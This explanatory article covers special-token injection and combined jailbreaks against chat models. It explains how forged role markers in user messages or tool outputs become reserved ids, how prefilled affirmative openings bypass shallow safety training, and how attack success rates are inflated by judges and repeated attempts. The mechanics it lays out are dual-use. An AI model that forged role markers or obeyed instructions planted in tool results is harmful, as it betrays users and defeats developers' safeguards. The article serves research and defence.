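# Special-token injection and combined jailbreaks: how they work and how far they raise attack success

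## Chat templates, special tokens and jailbreaks

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks change the wording of the request, for instance by putting it in a story or arguing for it. Special-token injection instead exploits how the conversation is laid out. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one stream of text, in which a few reserved symbols mark where each speaker begins and ends. An attacker who imitates those symbols can make part of a message look like somebody else's words, including the model's own. Attackers also combine several techniques in a single prompt, and several research groups have reported that such combinations succeed more often than the individual techniques. Whether a combination does succeed more often, and why, depends on how each technique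 changes the text that the model continues.

### From a conversation to a row of ids

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, its id. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Tell me a story", which could become four tokens, one per word. Each id selects a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and the model computes with these vectors, not the letters themselves. The documentation of Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly downloadable models, distinguishes regular tokens, which represent text, from control tokens, also called special tokens, which represent functions.

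A language model processes a chat like any other text. The chat "is still just a sequence of tokens," according to *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

In a proposed code change on Hugging Face, for example, someone printed the ids that the tokenizer of Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller Qwen models, produces for a short chat. In the chat, the user says "Hello assistant", the assistant answers "Hello user", the user asks "How are you?" and the assistant answers "I'm good".

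The software starts with a list of four messages, each with a role attached. The chat template, a fixed layout that comes with the model, writes the list out as one string: an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the message, a closing marker, another line break, and so on to the end. The tokenizer turns that string into 35 ids. The first turn comes out as 151644, 872, 198, 9707, 17847, 151645, 198. Here 151644 is the opening marker, 872 is the role name "user", 198 is the line break, 9707 and 17847 are "Hello" and "assistant", and 151645 is the closing marker. The second turn starts 151644, 77091, 198, where 77091 is the role name "assistant". (The same word has a different id inside the greeting because a space precedes it there.)

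Only 11 of the 35 tokens come from the user's and assistant's messages. The rest are formatting, including an empty pair of markers where Qwen3 would otherwise put its reasoning. "Hello" has the same id whether the user or the assistant says it, so a word's id doesn't identify who wrote it. The role names are also ordinary vocabulary, and "user" marks the start of a turn because of the reserved id in front of it.

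A special token exists both as a text marker that anybody can type and as a reserved id, with its own learned vector, that the model receives. If someone types the marker into a message, the tokenizer may split it into several ordinary tokens or convert it into the reserved id, depending on how the surrounding software calls the tokenizer.

Other developers use different markers for the same job. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) uses token 200006 for the start of a message, 200007 for its end and 200008 for the point where the header stops and the content begins. It also ranks five roles for resolving conflicting instructions, in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation lists four roles, including "ipython" for tool output. Even two chat models that both started from Mistral-7B use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong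 ones would make either model drastically worse.

The template also gets the model to start a reply. After a user message such as "How are you?", the software closes the user's turn and ends the prompt with the opening marker and the role name "assistant". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In its training conversations, an assistant's reply always came after those tokens, so a reply is the likely continuation. When the model produces a closing marker, the software stops generation. Hugging Face notes that without the assistant marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Meta's *Llama 3* format accordingly requires every prompt to end with the last user message and the assistant header.

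### Markers as a learned convention

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and at this stage the markers of a chat template have no special meaning to it. They gain that meaning through instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on many example conversations written in the template. The model learns to process text after a user marker as a request and text after an assistant marker as its own answer. If developers want some roles to take priority over others, they have to train the model to do that too.

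The model's response to chat-template markers is a statistical habit in its weights. No separate channel carries the speaker's identity, and no component of the model checks whether a marker came from the serving software or from inside a message. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) attribute the weakness to the fact that the model has to follow the template's rigid format but the user does not. Text can also imitate a role without using its markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped an entire conversation in user markers and found that the model still internally represented passages written in the style of a model's reasoning as its own reasoning.

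### Why the first words of a reply matter

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain card tricks. When a user asks about one, the model puts most of the probability for the first token on words that begin a refusal. The opening words change the probability of every later token. An explanation is unlikely to follow "Sorry, I can't", and a refusal is unlikely to follow "Sure, the trick works like this", because texts that begin by agreeing seldom turn into refusals.

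Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can write the opening words of its reply and have the model continue from them, which is called prefilling. Prefilling also has legitimate uses, such as making a model answer in a particular data format. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that most online services do not let users write text in the model's part of the conversation. An attacker who can send only user messages has to induce the affirmative opening indirectly, for example with an adversarial suffix that makes it likely or a forged assistant turn that already contains it.

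*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's safety depended on those first words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote the whole reply itself. When its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.

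Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each token of the same harmful answers. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, which is zero where the two models' probabilities p and q agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so the trained model behaved much like the untrained one further into a harmful answer. When they fixed more of the harmful answer's opening tokens, the trained models' attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack works, rose from near zero to over 50%. They attributed this to the training data. Nobody writes example answers that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful beginning for training to penalise.

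### What later work adds

The models in that study are now old, but newer models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 recent downloadable models and got harmful replies from all of them by prefilling the start of the reply, though some reasoning models resisted better. Their success rates count an attack as successful if any one of several attempts works, so a single prompt would succeed less often. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treated it as normal for current models that safety training affects only the first few tokens of a reply.

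Two explanations of why training concentrates on the first tokens have appeared since. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to the structure of the training loss. An early token influences the prediction of every later one, so it receives a training signal from many terms of the loss, while a late token receives it from few. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the base model can already finish a refusal once it is under way, which leaves training little to correct in the later words. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that point (the quantity that drives learning) is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). The theorem describes an idealised model. In their measurements on two Llama models, the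 probabilities rose steeply after the first few tokens, which fits the explanation, but levelled off at around 0.5, where the bound guarantees nothing.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after many safe tokens. The opening is therefore the easiest place to turn a reply harmful, but an attack can also work later in the reply.

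*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to write out a chain of thought before answering. While the reasoning models read a harmful request, an internal signal associated with refusal stayed close to its level in ordinary chat models, but it dropped at the first token they generated. Forcing a single safety-related word such as "Safety" into that position cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% on one model and from 37.4% to 4.5% on another. Longer phrases did not reliably do better.

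Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that a simple classifier could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the model's internal state at the first thinking token. Its balanced accuracy was 76 to 88% across four open reasoning models. A classifier that saw only the word itself did little better than chance. Replacing the first word by force can still change what comes next, and the two results are compatible if the natural first word varies too little to help predict refusal. Yang and colleagues observed that nearly all replies from their models began with words like "Okay", including those that ended in refusal.

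Ri and colleagues also saw the signal build up sharply near the end of the prompt, just before the model begins to write. Turning thinking on or off left the outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header tokens again partway through a reply and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless replies were far easier to tell apart at those tokens than at the ordinary words around them, so the model's own assessment of harm is unusually clear at the assistant header.

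Developers can train models to stay safe later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between positions 20 and 100, and improves resistance to prefilled openings. Protecting only the opening is not enough. Yang and colleagues trained a special token to go at the start of the reply, and on one model it cut ASR for plain harmful requests from 37.3% to 2.2%. Against an optimised suffix, the same token cut ASR only from 62.0% to 25.3%. They suspect that jailbreaks often act earlier, by affecting whether the model recognises the request as harmful.

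### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break the developer's rule about what it may produce. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and someone else has hidden instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) describes the standard case. A user gives a task to an agent, a model that can act through tools, and the agent calls a tool whose output contains the attacker's instruction. The attacker can change only that output and cannot see the user's request or the agent's own instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out every step of the planted task.

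The best measurements of how special tokens affect attacks come from prompt injection, largely because success is easier to judge. An agent either completes the planted task or does not, whereas someone has to decide whether a jailbroken reply is harmful. The comparison can also be cleaner, as when Chang and colleagues planted the same instruction once as plain text and once inside forged role markers. The markers raised the average success rate across six models from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents.

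That gain does not automatically carry over to jailbreaks. Text in a tool's output has the lowest rank in the conversation, and a forged user marker raises it to a role with the authority to give orders. A jailbreaker already has the user's role, but can use forged markers to make the model's reply seem to have begun or an instruction seem to come from the system. Ye and colleagues count such jailbreaks as prompt injections because the text is presented under a role it does not have, so the distinction between the two depends partly on the definition used.

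### The jailbreaks that serve as baselines

Researchers who test special tokens or combined attacks usually compare them with, or add them to, a handful of older jailbreaks:

- GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, usually unreadable, that makes an affirmative opening likely.
- AutoDAN breeds readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the more successful ones.
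- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- DeepInception hides the request in a story with further stories nested inside it.
- GPTFuzzer makes random changes to jailbreak prompts that people wrote and keeps the variants that work.
- PAP rephrases the request with techniques of human persuasion, such as an appeal to expert authority.

Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to three weaknesses. A model may put helpfulness before harmlessness, its safety training may not have covered that kind of input, or the training may have covered it too thinly to withstand small changes. Attacks that exploit at least two of these weaknesses form a fourth, mixed group. A nested story and an unreadable suffix plausibly exploit different weaknesses, which is a reason to expect the pair to work better than either alone. But many of these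 methods push the model to start its reply by agreeing, and if one technique already achieves that, a second adds little.

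## How attack success is counted

The ASR of a jailbreak depends on how researchers count successes. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse 50 questions about card tricks. A researcher puts each question through the attack, collects up to K replies to it, and passes them to a judge, which may be a rule, a model or a person. With n questions,

ASR = (1/n) × (number of questions qᵢ for which J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 on at least one attempt t ≤ K)

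Here yᵢₜ is the model's t-th reply to question qᵢ, and J is 1 if the judge accepts the reply as a success and 0 if not. If the judge accepts at least one reply for 20 of the 50 questions, the ASR is 40%, whether the researcher collected one reply per question or a thousand. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure counts goals reached and not attacks that worked.

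The researcher has to choose the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and a baseline for comparison. Each choice can change the reported figure a great deal, even when the attack and the model stay the same.

### The test requests

AdvBench, which many jailbreak studies use, has 520 requests. Jenny, Dentan and colleagues sorted them with a language model in *Activation Surgery* (2026) and found that 45% concerned cyberattacks, 44% misinformation or discrimination, and 11% weapons and violence. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) uses SORRY-Bench, a set published in 2025 for testing refusal systematically.

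Scores on different prompt sets are not interchangeable. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) applied the same nine attacks to requests from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, with one target model and one judge. The model did not refuse 42.8% of the AdvBench prompts and 58.1% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts. Part of the gap came from the different mix of topics in the two sets.

Some sets also contain requests that nobody needs to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, in which models had answered 31 to 52% of them without any attack. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to break. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

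### What each kind of judge miscounts

The simplest judge is a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using a set of 50 AdvBench requests that leaves out the full set's near-duplicates, and scored the replies in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its ASR was 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Phrase matching can also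 miss a success, when a model apologises and then answers.

A trained classifier predicts the label that a person would give. Some studies used toxic-language classifiers, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that a rude reply may not answer the request and that a harmful answer may be polite. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, has its own classifier, trained to recognise whether a reply carries out a particular harmful request. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared this classifier with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the replies that people called harmful, but 16.5% of all the replies it flagged were harmless.

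Gao also prompted three small chat models to act as judges. Unlike the classifier, they undercounted harmful replies, catching between 5.9% and 64.8% of them. For the same 596 replies, the implied attack success rate is about 45% by the human majority, 53% by the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% by the three chat models. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better wording might have narrowed the gap.

Bin Safi had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Their compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, and the three smallest models labeled most of the compliant replies as evasion. The instructions described evasion partly by its form, such as fiction or disclaimers, and the small models seem to have relied on form even when a story contained the answer. This error matters when counting the success of attacks that hide a request in a story.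 On a second set of 900 replies, one of the small models labeled no replies as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them because most were plain refusals. Human annotators put compliance on the first set at 27.1%, close to the highest of the eight models' rates, though the effective sample was only 59 replies.

Graded scores try to measure how much a reply actually gives away. Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT in 2024 after finding that many apparently successful jailbreaks were empty: the model did not refuse, but its reply contained little of use. Their judge decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

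score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to explain a card trick but says only that practice is important, if the judge rates it 1 on both scales. Ratings of 4 and 3 give a score of 0.625, which counts as a success at Nguyen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. Neither scale measures whether the explanation is correct, so a fluent account of the wrong method can score well.

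Mu compared six judging methods with human labels on two sets of replies, one of 400 and one of 330. StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best, at 92.3% and 95.2%. The JADES team also made the first set, and the replies in both sets come from models that are now old.

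*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used 6,642 human labels and found judges much less reliable. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did little better than chance. But people had labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that make judges look accurate elsewhere and left the doubtful cases. The two results are compatible because a judge can be right about nine in ten replies overall and still be close to useless on the replies that decide whether one attack beats another.

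Human annotators also disagree. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two annotators agreed on 76.0% of 288 replies, less often than either agreed with a judge built on GPT-5-mini. Different studies may also use different criteria for success. Schwinn and colleagues' annotators marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Jenny and colleagues required an answer someone could act on. They found that a GPT-4.1 judge often accepted vague answers, so they inspected the best candidates by hand.

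Using the same judge for two attacks does not remove the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one attempt per request. If an attack truly works on a share α of the requests, and the judge accepts a share T of real successes and a share F of failures, then

expected ASR = T × α + F × (1 − α)

If two attacks each work on 10% of requests and a judge accepts 90% of real successes, their measured success rates still depend on how many failures the judge wrongly accepts. If it accepts 5% of the first attack's failures, that attack scores 13.5%. If the second attack produces confused replies and the judge accepts 20% of its failures, that attack scores 27%. Adding an unreadable suffix to a prompt could plausibly confuse replies in this way and so appear to double the prompt's success rate.

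### The jailbreak tax

Even a real answer may be worse than the one the model would have given without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions whose answers they could check. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse biology or mathematics, by instruction or by further training, and reworded harmless sums so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

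tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusal training

The second accuracy covers only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect it. The largest loss of accuracy was 92%. PAIR's repeated rewriting was among the techniques that reduced accuracy most, while a prompt filled with many example exchanges reduced it little. A technique's success rate had no clear connection to its tax.

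An attack with a higher ASR can therefore yield fewer correct answers. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. If an attack gets it to answer 90% of the questions at a tax of 60%, the model answers 32% of all the questions correctly. If another attack gets it to answer only 60% of the questions, but at a tax of 5%, the model answers 51% correctly.

Nikolić and colleagues compared three Llama models and found that the larger ones did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Newer models do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The loss also grew with the number of tokens the jailbreak added (a rank correlation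 of 0.69), which is a reason to expect long combined prompts to reduce accuracy more than short ones. The questions were harmless. The researchers kept the best of ten ways of asking them, so the figures apply to an attacker patient enough to try several.

### Repeated attempts and the baseline

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

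1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. In that comparison, a method that varied how the model picks its words had an ASR of 89%, against 31% for the optimised suffixes of GCG, but the first method had 392 replies per request to choose from and GCG had one.

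Repeating a request often succeeds even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with a similar number of attempts and a different judge, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The original baseline for that model, with one attempt per request, was 31%.

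Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each on a Llama 2 model that had refused all of them when asked once. The attack success rate rose to 100% when replies were judged by refusal phrases and 50% when they were judged by the StrongREJECT criteria. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the rest were incoherent. More attempts also give a judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, it has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 harmless replies.

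The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, which uses nested stories, and an automatic rewriting method on the same model. When DeepInception got one reply per request and the rewriting method got up to 25, the rewriting method had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When each got at most five replies, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% to 16%, although this change also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one.

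Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied this growth directly. They sampled replies to randomly altered copies of each request and counted a success if any reply passed. Over many models, the result roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted for each model. If b were 0.5 and the ASR were 25% at some N, it would be 50% at four times as many samples and 71% at sixteen times as many. The curve let Hughes and colleagues forecast results from a tenth of the samples.

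The growth is slower than the formula for a single request suggests because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. If one request succeeds on half of all attempts and another on one in a thousand, their average success rate is about 50% after ten attempts at each and 82% after a thousand. Applying the formula to their average probability per attempt, 25%, would give 94% after ten. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar split, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every draw, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 draws.

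The shape of the curve is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and attributes a faster rise at large N to the limited number of requests in the data. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, note that Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so the attempts were not strictly independent. False positives also raise the curve. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, which lowers it too much when a request has several flagged replies.

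### Stacked attacks and pooled attempts

A researcher can combine two attacks by putting both techniques into one prompt, which makes a stacked attack, or by trying them in separate prompts and counting a success if either works, which gives a pooled rate. Pooling raises the ASR without any interaction between the techniques. If the attacks work on shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, and success with one says nothing about success with the other, the pooled rate is

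1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With two attacks at 40% each, this is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. The first attack works on 40 requests out of 100, and the second works on 40% of the remaining 60, which adds 24. If the attacks are not independent, the pooled rate depends on how far their successes overlap:

| Successes of two attacks at 40% each | Requests (of 100) on which both work | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
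| On the same requests | 40 | 40% |
| Independent | 16 | 64% |
| On different requests | 0 | 80% |

Now suppose an attack that stacks both techniques reaches 55%. It beats each technique alone, but if the two are independent, an attacker would do better to try them one after the other. The stack shows synergy only if it beats the pooled rate. This is a demanding test, since the pooled rate allows two attempts instead of one. A stack that fails it may still be useful to someone with only one attempt.

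The independence formula can overestimate the pooled rate that a stack must beat. Suppose that both attacks always work on 30 of 100 requests, and that each attack independently has a one-in-seven chance of working on each of the other 70. Each attack still scores 40%, but the pooled rate is only about 49%, so a stack at 55% would beat it. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that requests were very uneven in difficulty, so this kind of overlap is likely in practice. Researchers who record the outcome for each request can count the pooled rate directly, without assuming independence.

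They also need enough requests. With 50 requests, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about 14 percentage points in either direction (a 95% interval), which is more than the gap between 49% and 55%. With all 520 requests in AdvBench, the margin is about 4 points.

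## How typed text becomes a special token, and how to prevent it

An attacker forges a turn by typing a marker into a message or a web page. The forgery is most convincing if the tokenizer converts the marker into the same reserved id the server would have written, and most tokenizers do this by default.

### The table of reserved strings

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page describes how its Tokenizers library processes ordinary text in four steps. A normaliser cleans up the characters, for example by turning capitals into lower case. A pre-tokeniser cuts the text into word-like chunks. A subword model splits each chunk into tokens from its vocabulary and looks up their ids. A post-processor then adds any tokens that every input needs. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, "hello world" becomes the chunks "hello" and " world", then the ids 9906 and 1917. The post-processor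 adds the ids 1 at the front and 2 at the end to mark where the text starts and stops.

Special tokens skip these steps. Every tokenizer has a table of added tokens, which are strings with their own ids, and the software searches the text for them before doing anything else. According to a comment in the source code of Docs.rs' *fastokens 0.2.0*, a program that reads Hugging Face's tokenizer files, text that matches the table gets its id directly, and the text between matches goes through the normal steps.

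Suppose someone sends Qwen3 a greeting followed by the marker that opens a turn. The software finds the marker in the table and gives it the id 151644, as it would for a genuine turn. Without the table, the subword model would have split the marker's twelve characters into six ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that both versions turn back into the same text, so a developer reading the server's logs can't tell which one the model received.

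The chat template doesn't prevent special-token injection, because it runs before the tokenizer. The tokenizer then searches the finished string for markers, and that string doesn't show which ones the server wrote and which came from the user.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In SQL injection, an attack on websites, a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor types the character that closes a quotation, the database may run the rest of the input as a command. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in August 2024, compared the handling of special tokens to this attack. Karpathy gave the Llama 3 tokenizer a string containing the end-of-text marker, and with the default settings the tokenizer converted the marker to the reserved id 128001. He argued that software should never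 create special tokens by reading strings, and that developers should add them in separate code. He guessed that about half of existing code had bugs related to the problem.

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) gave an example in a blog post, using Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. By default, the tokenizer turned the marker for an assistant turn into the single id 32001. With split_special_tokens switched on, it produced six ordinary tokens instead. Karpathy and Willison both thought that Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template would probably avoid the problem too, though Willison wanted confirmation. But Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested the function on 256 tokenizers and found that typed markers became reserved ids in 99.6% of them.

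Special-token injection and SQL injection are both possible because commands and data travel in one string, but the fix for special-token injection is less complete. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. When a language model receives a forged marker as ordinary tokens, it still processes the instruction beside the marker and may follow it.

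### Where the path is open

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one with published parameters) also gets its chat template and list of special tokens, so an attacker knows exactly which strings to type. Zhan and colleagues tried six chat and tool markers on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running such models. All six reached the model as reserved ids, whether they appeared in a user's message or in a tool's output.

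Many hosted services accept only a list of messages with their roles. Customers can't write the template themselves, but they can still type a marker inside a message, and it ends up in the same string as the genuine markers. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues crashed several serving programs, including vLLM, by sending ordinary user messages that contained an image or video marker but no image or video. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) traces the vLLM crash to code that counted the reserved ids for images and then looked for image data that wasn't there. The typed text had evidently become a reserved id. The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.6.1 up to the fix in 0.20.0.

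The same talk reported that the attack worked on cloud platforms, including Google Vertex AI, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia NIM. All three companies fixed the problem after Ding and colleagues reported it. Four makers of open-source serving software had not responded by the time of the talk, and the developers of a fifth program, MLX, did not regard it as a vulnerability. The attack caused crashes, and an automated search found no way to read or alter other customers' conversations.

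A service can instead refuse any text that contains a marker. OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, raises an error by default when it finds a special token in the text, according to a copy of its source code at GeneNetwork, a genetics project. A comment in the code warns that people could use such tokens to trick a model. Zhan and colleagues excluded hosted services of this kind from their study because the forged marker never gets through.

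Rejecting text that contains special tokens can also block legitimate work on language models. In the forum thread *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop, a user of the coding tool Sourcegraph, was working through a repository that teaches how such models work. The tool would not accept the files as context because they contained special tokens. A reply on the forum said the block was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection.

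With a closed model, an attacker may not know the markers, and outsiders can't see which token ids the model receives. Karpathy found that ChatGPT could not repeat one end-of-text marker back to him, but he didn't know whether the service had deleted the marker or the marker had confused the model in some other way. Keeping markers secret makes them harder to forge, but it doesn't change how the tokenizer handles them, so only the server's own checks can stop someone who learns or guesses one.

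### An audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang and colleagues started from the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on a public model hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running code from the model's repository, which left 256. For each one, they rendered test conversations and noted which reserved ids the template produced. They then placed text in a user message and checked whether the tokenizer turned any of it into one of those ids. They counted a tokenizer as forgeable if this happened with at least one string.

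All 256 were forgeable. With split_special_tokens on, 145 of them (56.6%) still were:

| Developer or family | Tokenizers tested | Still forgeable with the option on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 50 (84.7%) |
| Nvidia | 11 | 9 (81.8%) |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 13 (72.2%) |
| IBM | 6 | 3 (50.0%) |
| AllenAI | 4 | 1 (25.0%) |
| Microsoft | 10 | 2 (20.0%) |
| Meta | 8 | 0 |
| Google | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0 |
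| Other | 132 | 67 (50.8%) |
| All | 256 | 145 (56.6%) |

Several of these families are small, so one more or one fewer forgeable tokenizer would change their percentages a lot. Without Qwen's 59 models, the overall share that stayed forgeable would be 48%.

The option is also off by default. Ding and colleagues put the share of open models that use it at about zero, and said that serving software would not start with it enabled. Developers who do use it have to tokenize the messages separately from the template. If the software renders the whole conversation first and then tokenizes it with the option on, the server's own markers are split into ordinary tokens along with the forged ones.

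### Why tool and reasoning markers escape

Each entry in the table of added tokens has a flag marking whether the token is "special". The tokenizer matches every entry in the table, but split_special_tokens turns off matching only for flagged entries. The tokenizer still converts unflagged markers to their reserved ids, without warning.

The option most often misses the markers around tool calls, tool results and a model's reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B's template, for example, uses eight reserved ids, and six of them belong to unflagged tokens. The option therefore fails on the markers that separate an agent's tool results from the rest of the conversation, and prompt injections usually appear in those results.

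Developers have a practical reason to leave these tokens unflagged, because the flag also affects how the software turns a model's reply back into text. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page for its Transformers library, the software can drop special tokens from the decoded reply. An added token without the flag stays in the reply but is still never split when the input is tokenized. Tool-call markers have to survive decoding because the serving program uses them to find the call. For example, vLLM's code for handling DeepSeek-V3.1 tool calls checks the decoded reply for the opening marker and reports no tool call if it is missing. A Hugging Face user called mgrella proposed a change to one model's files, *Remove tool_call from special tokens*, that took the two tool-call markers off the special list. Such a change can make tool calls work, but it also means the option no longer applies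 to the markers.

### A second count, with different rules

Zhan and colleagues also checked the most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, but they kept going down the list until they had 400 usable ones. They grouped models whose tokenizers behaved identically, which gave 67 configurations. In 33 of those, the option left intact at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could use. These 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%.

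The 64% and 56.6% figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted a model if a typed string could produce any reserved id that its template normally writes, including the ids that open and close a user's turn. Zhan and colleagues counted only tool and reasoning markers, and only if the id appeared in the finished prompt when someone typed the marker and was absent otherwise. This excludes markers that the template would have written anyway. An attacker can still gain from adding an extra copy of such a marker, so Zhan and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

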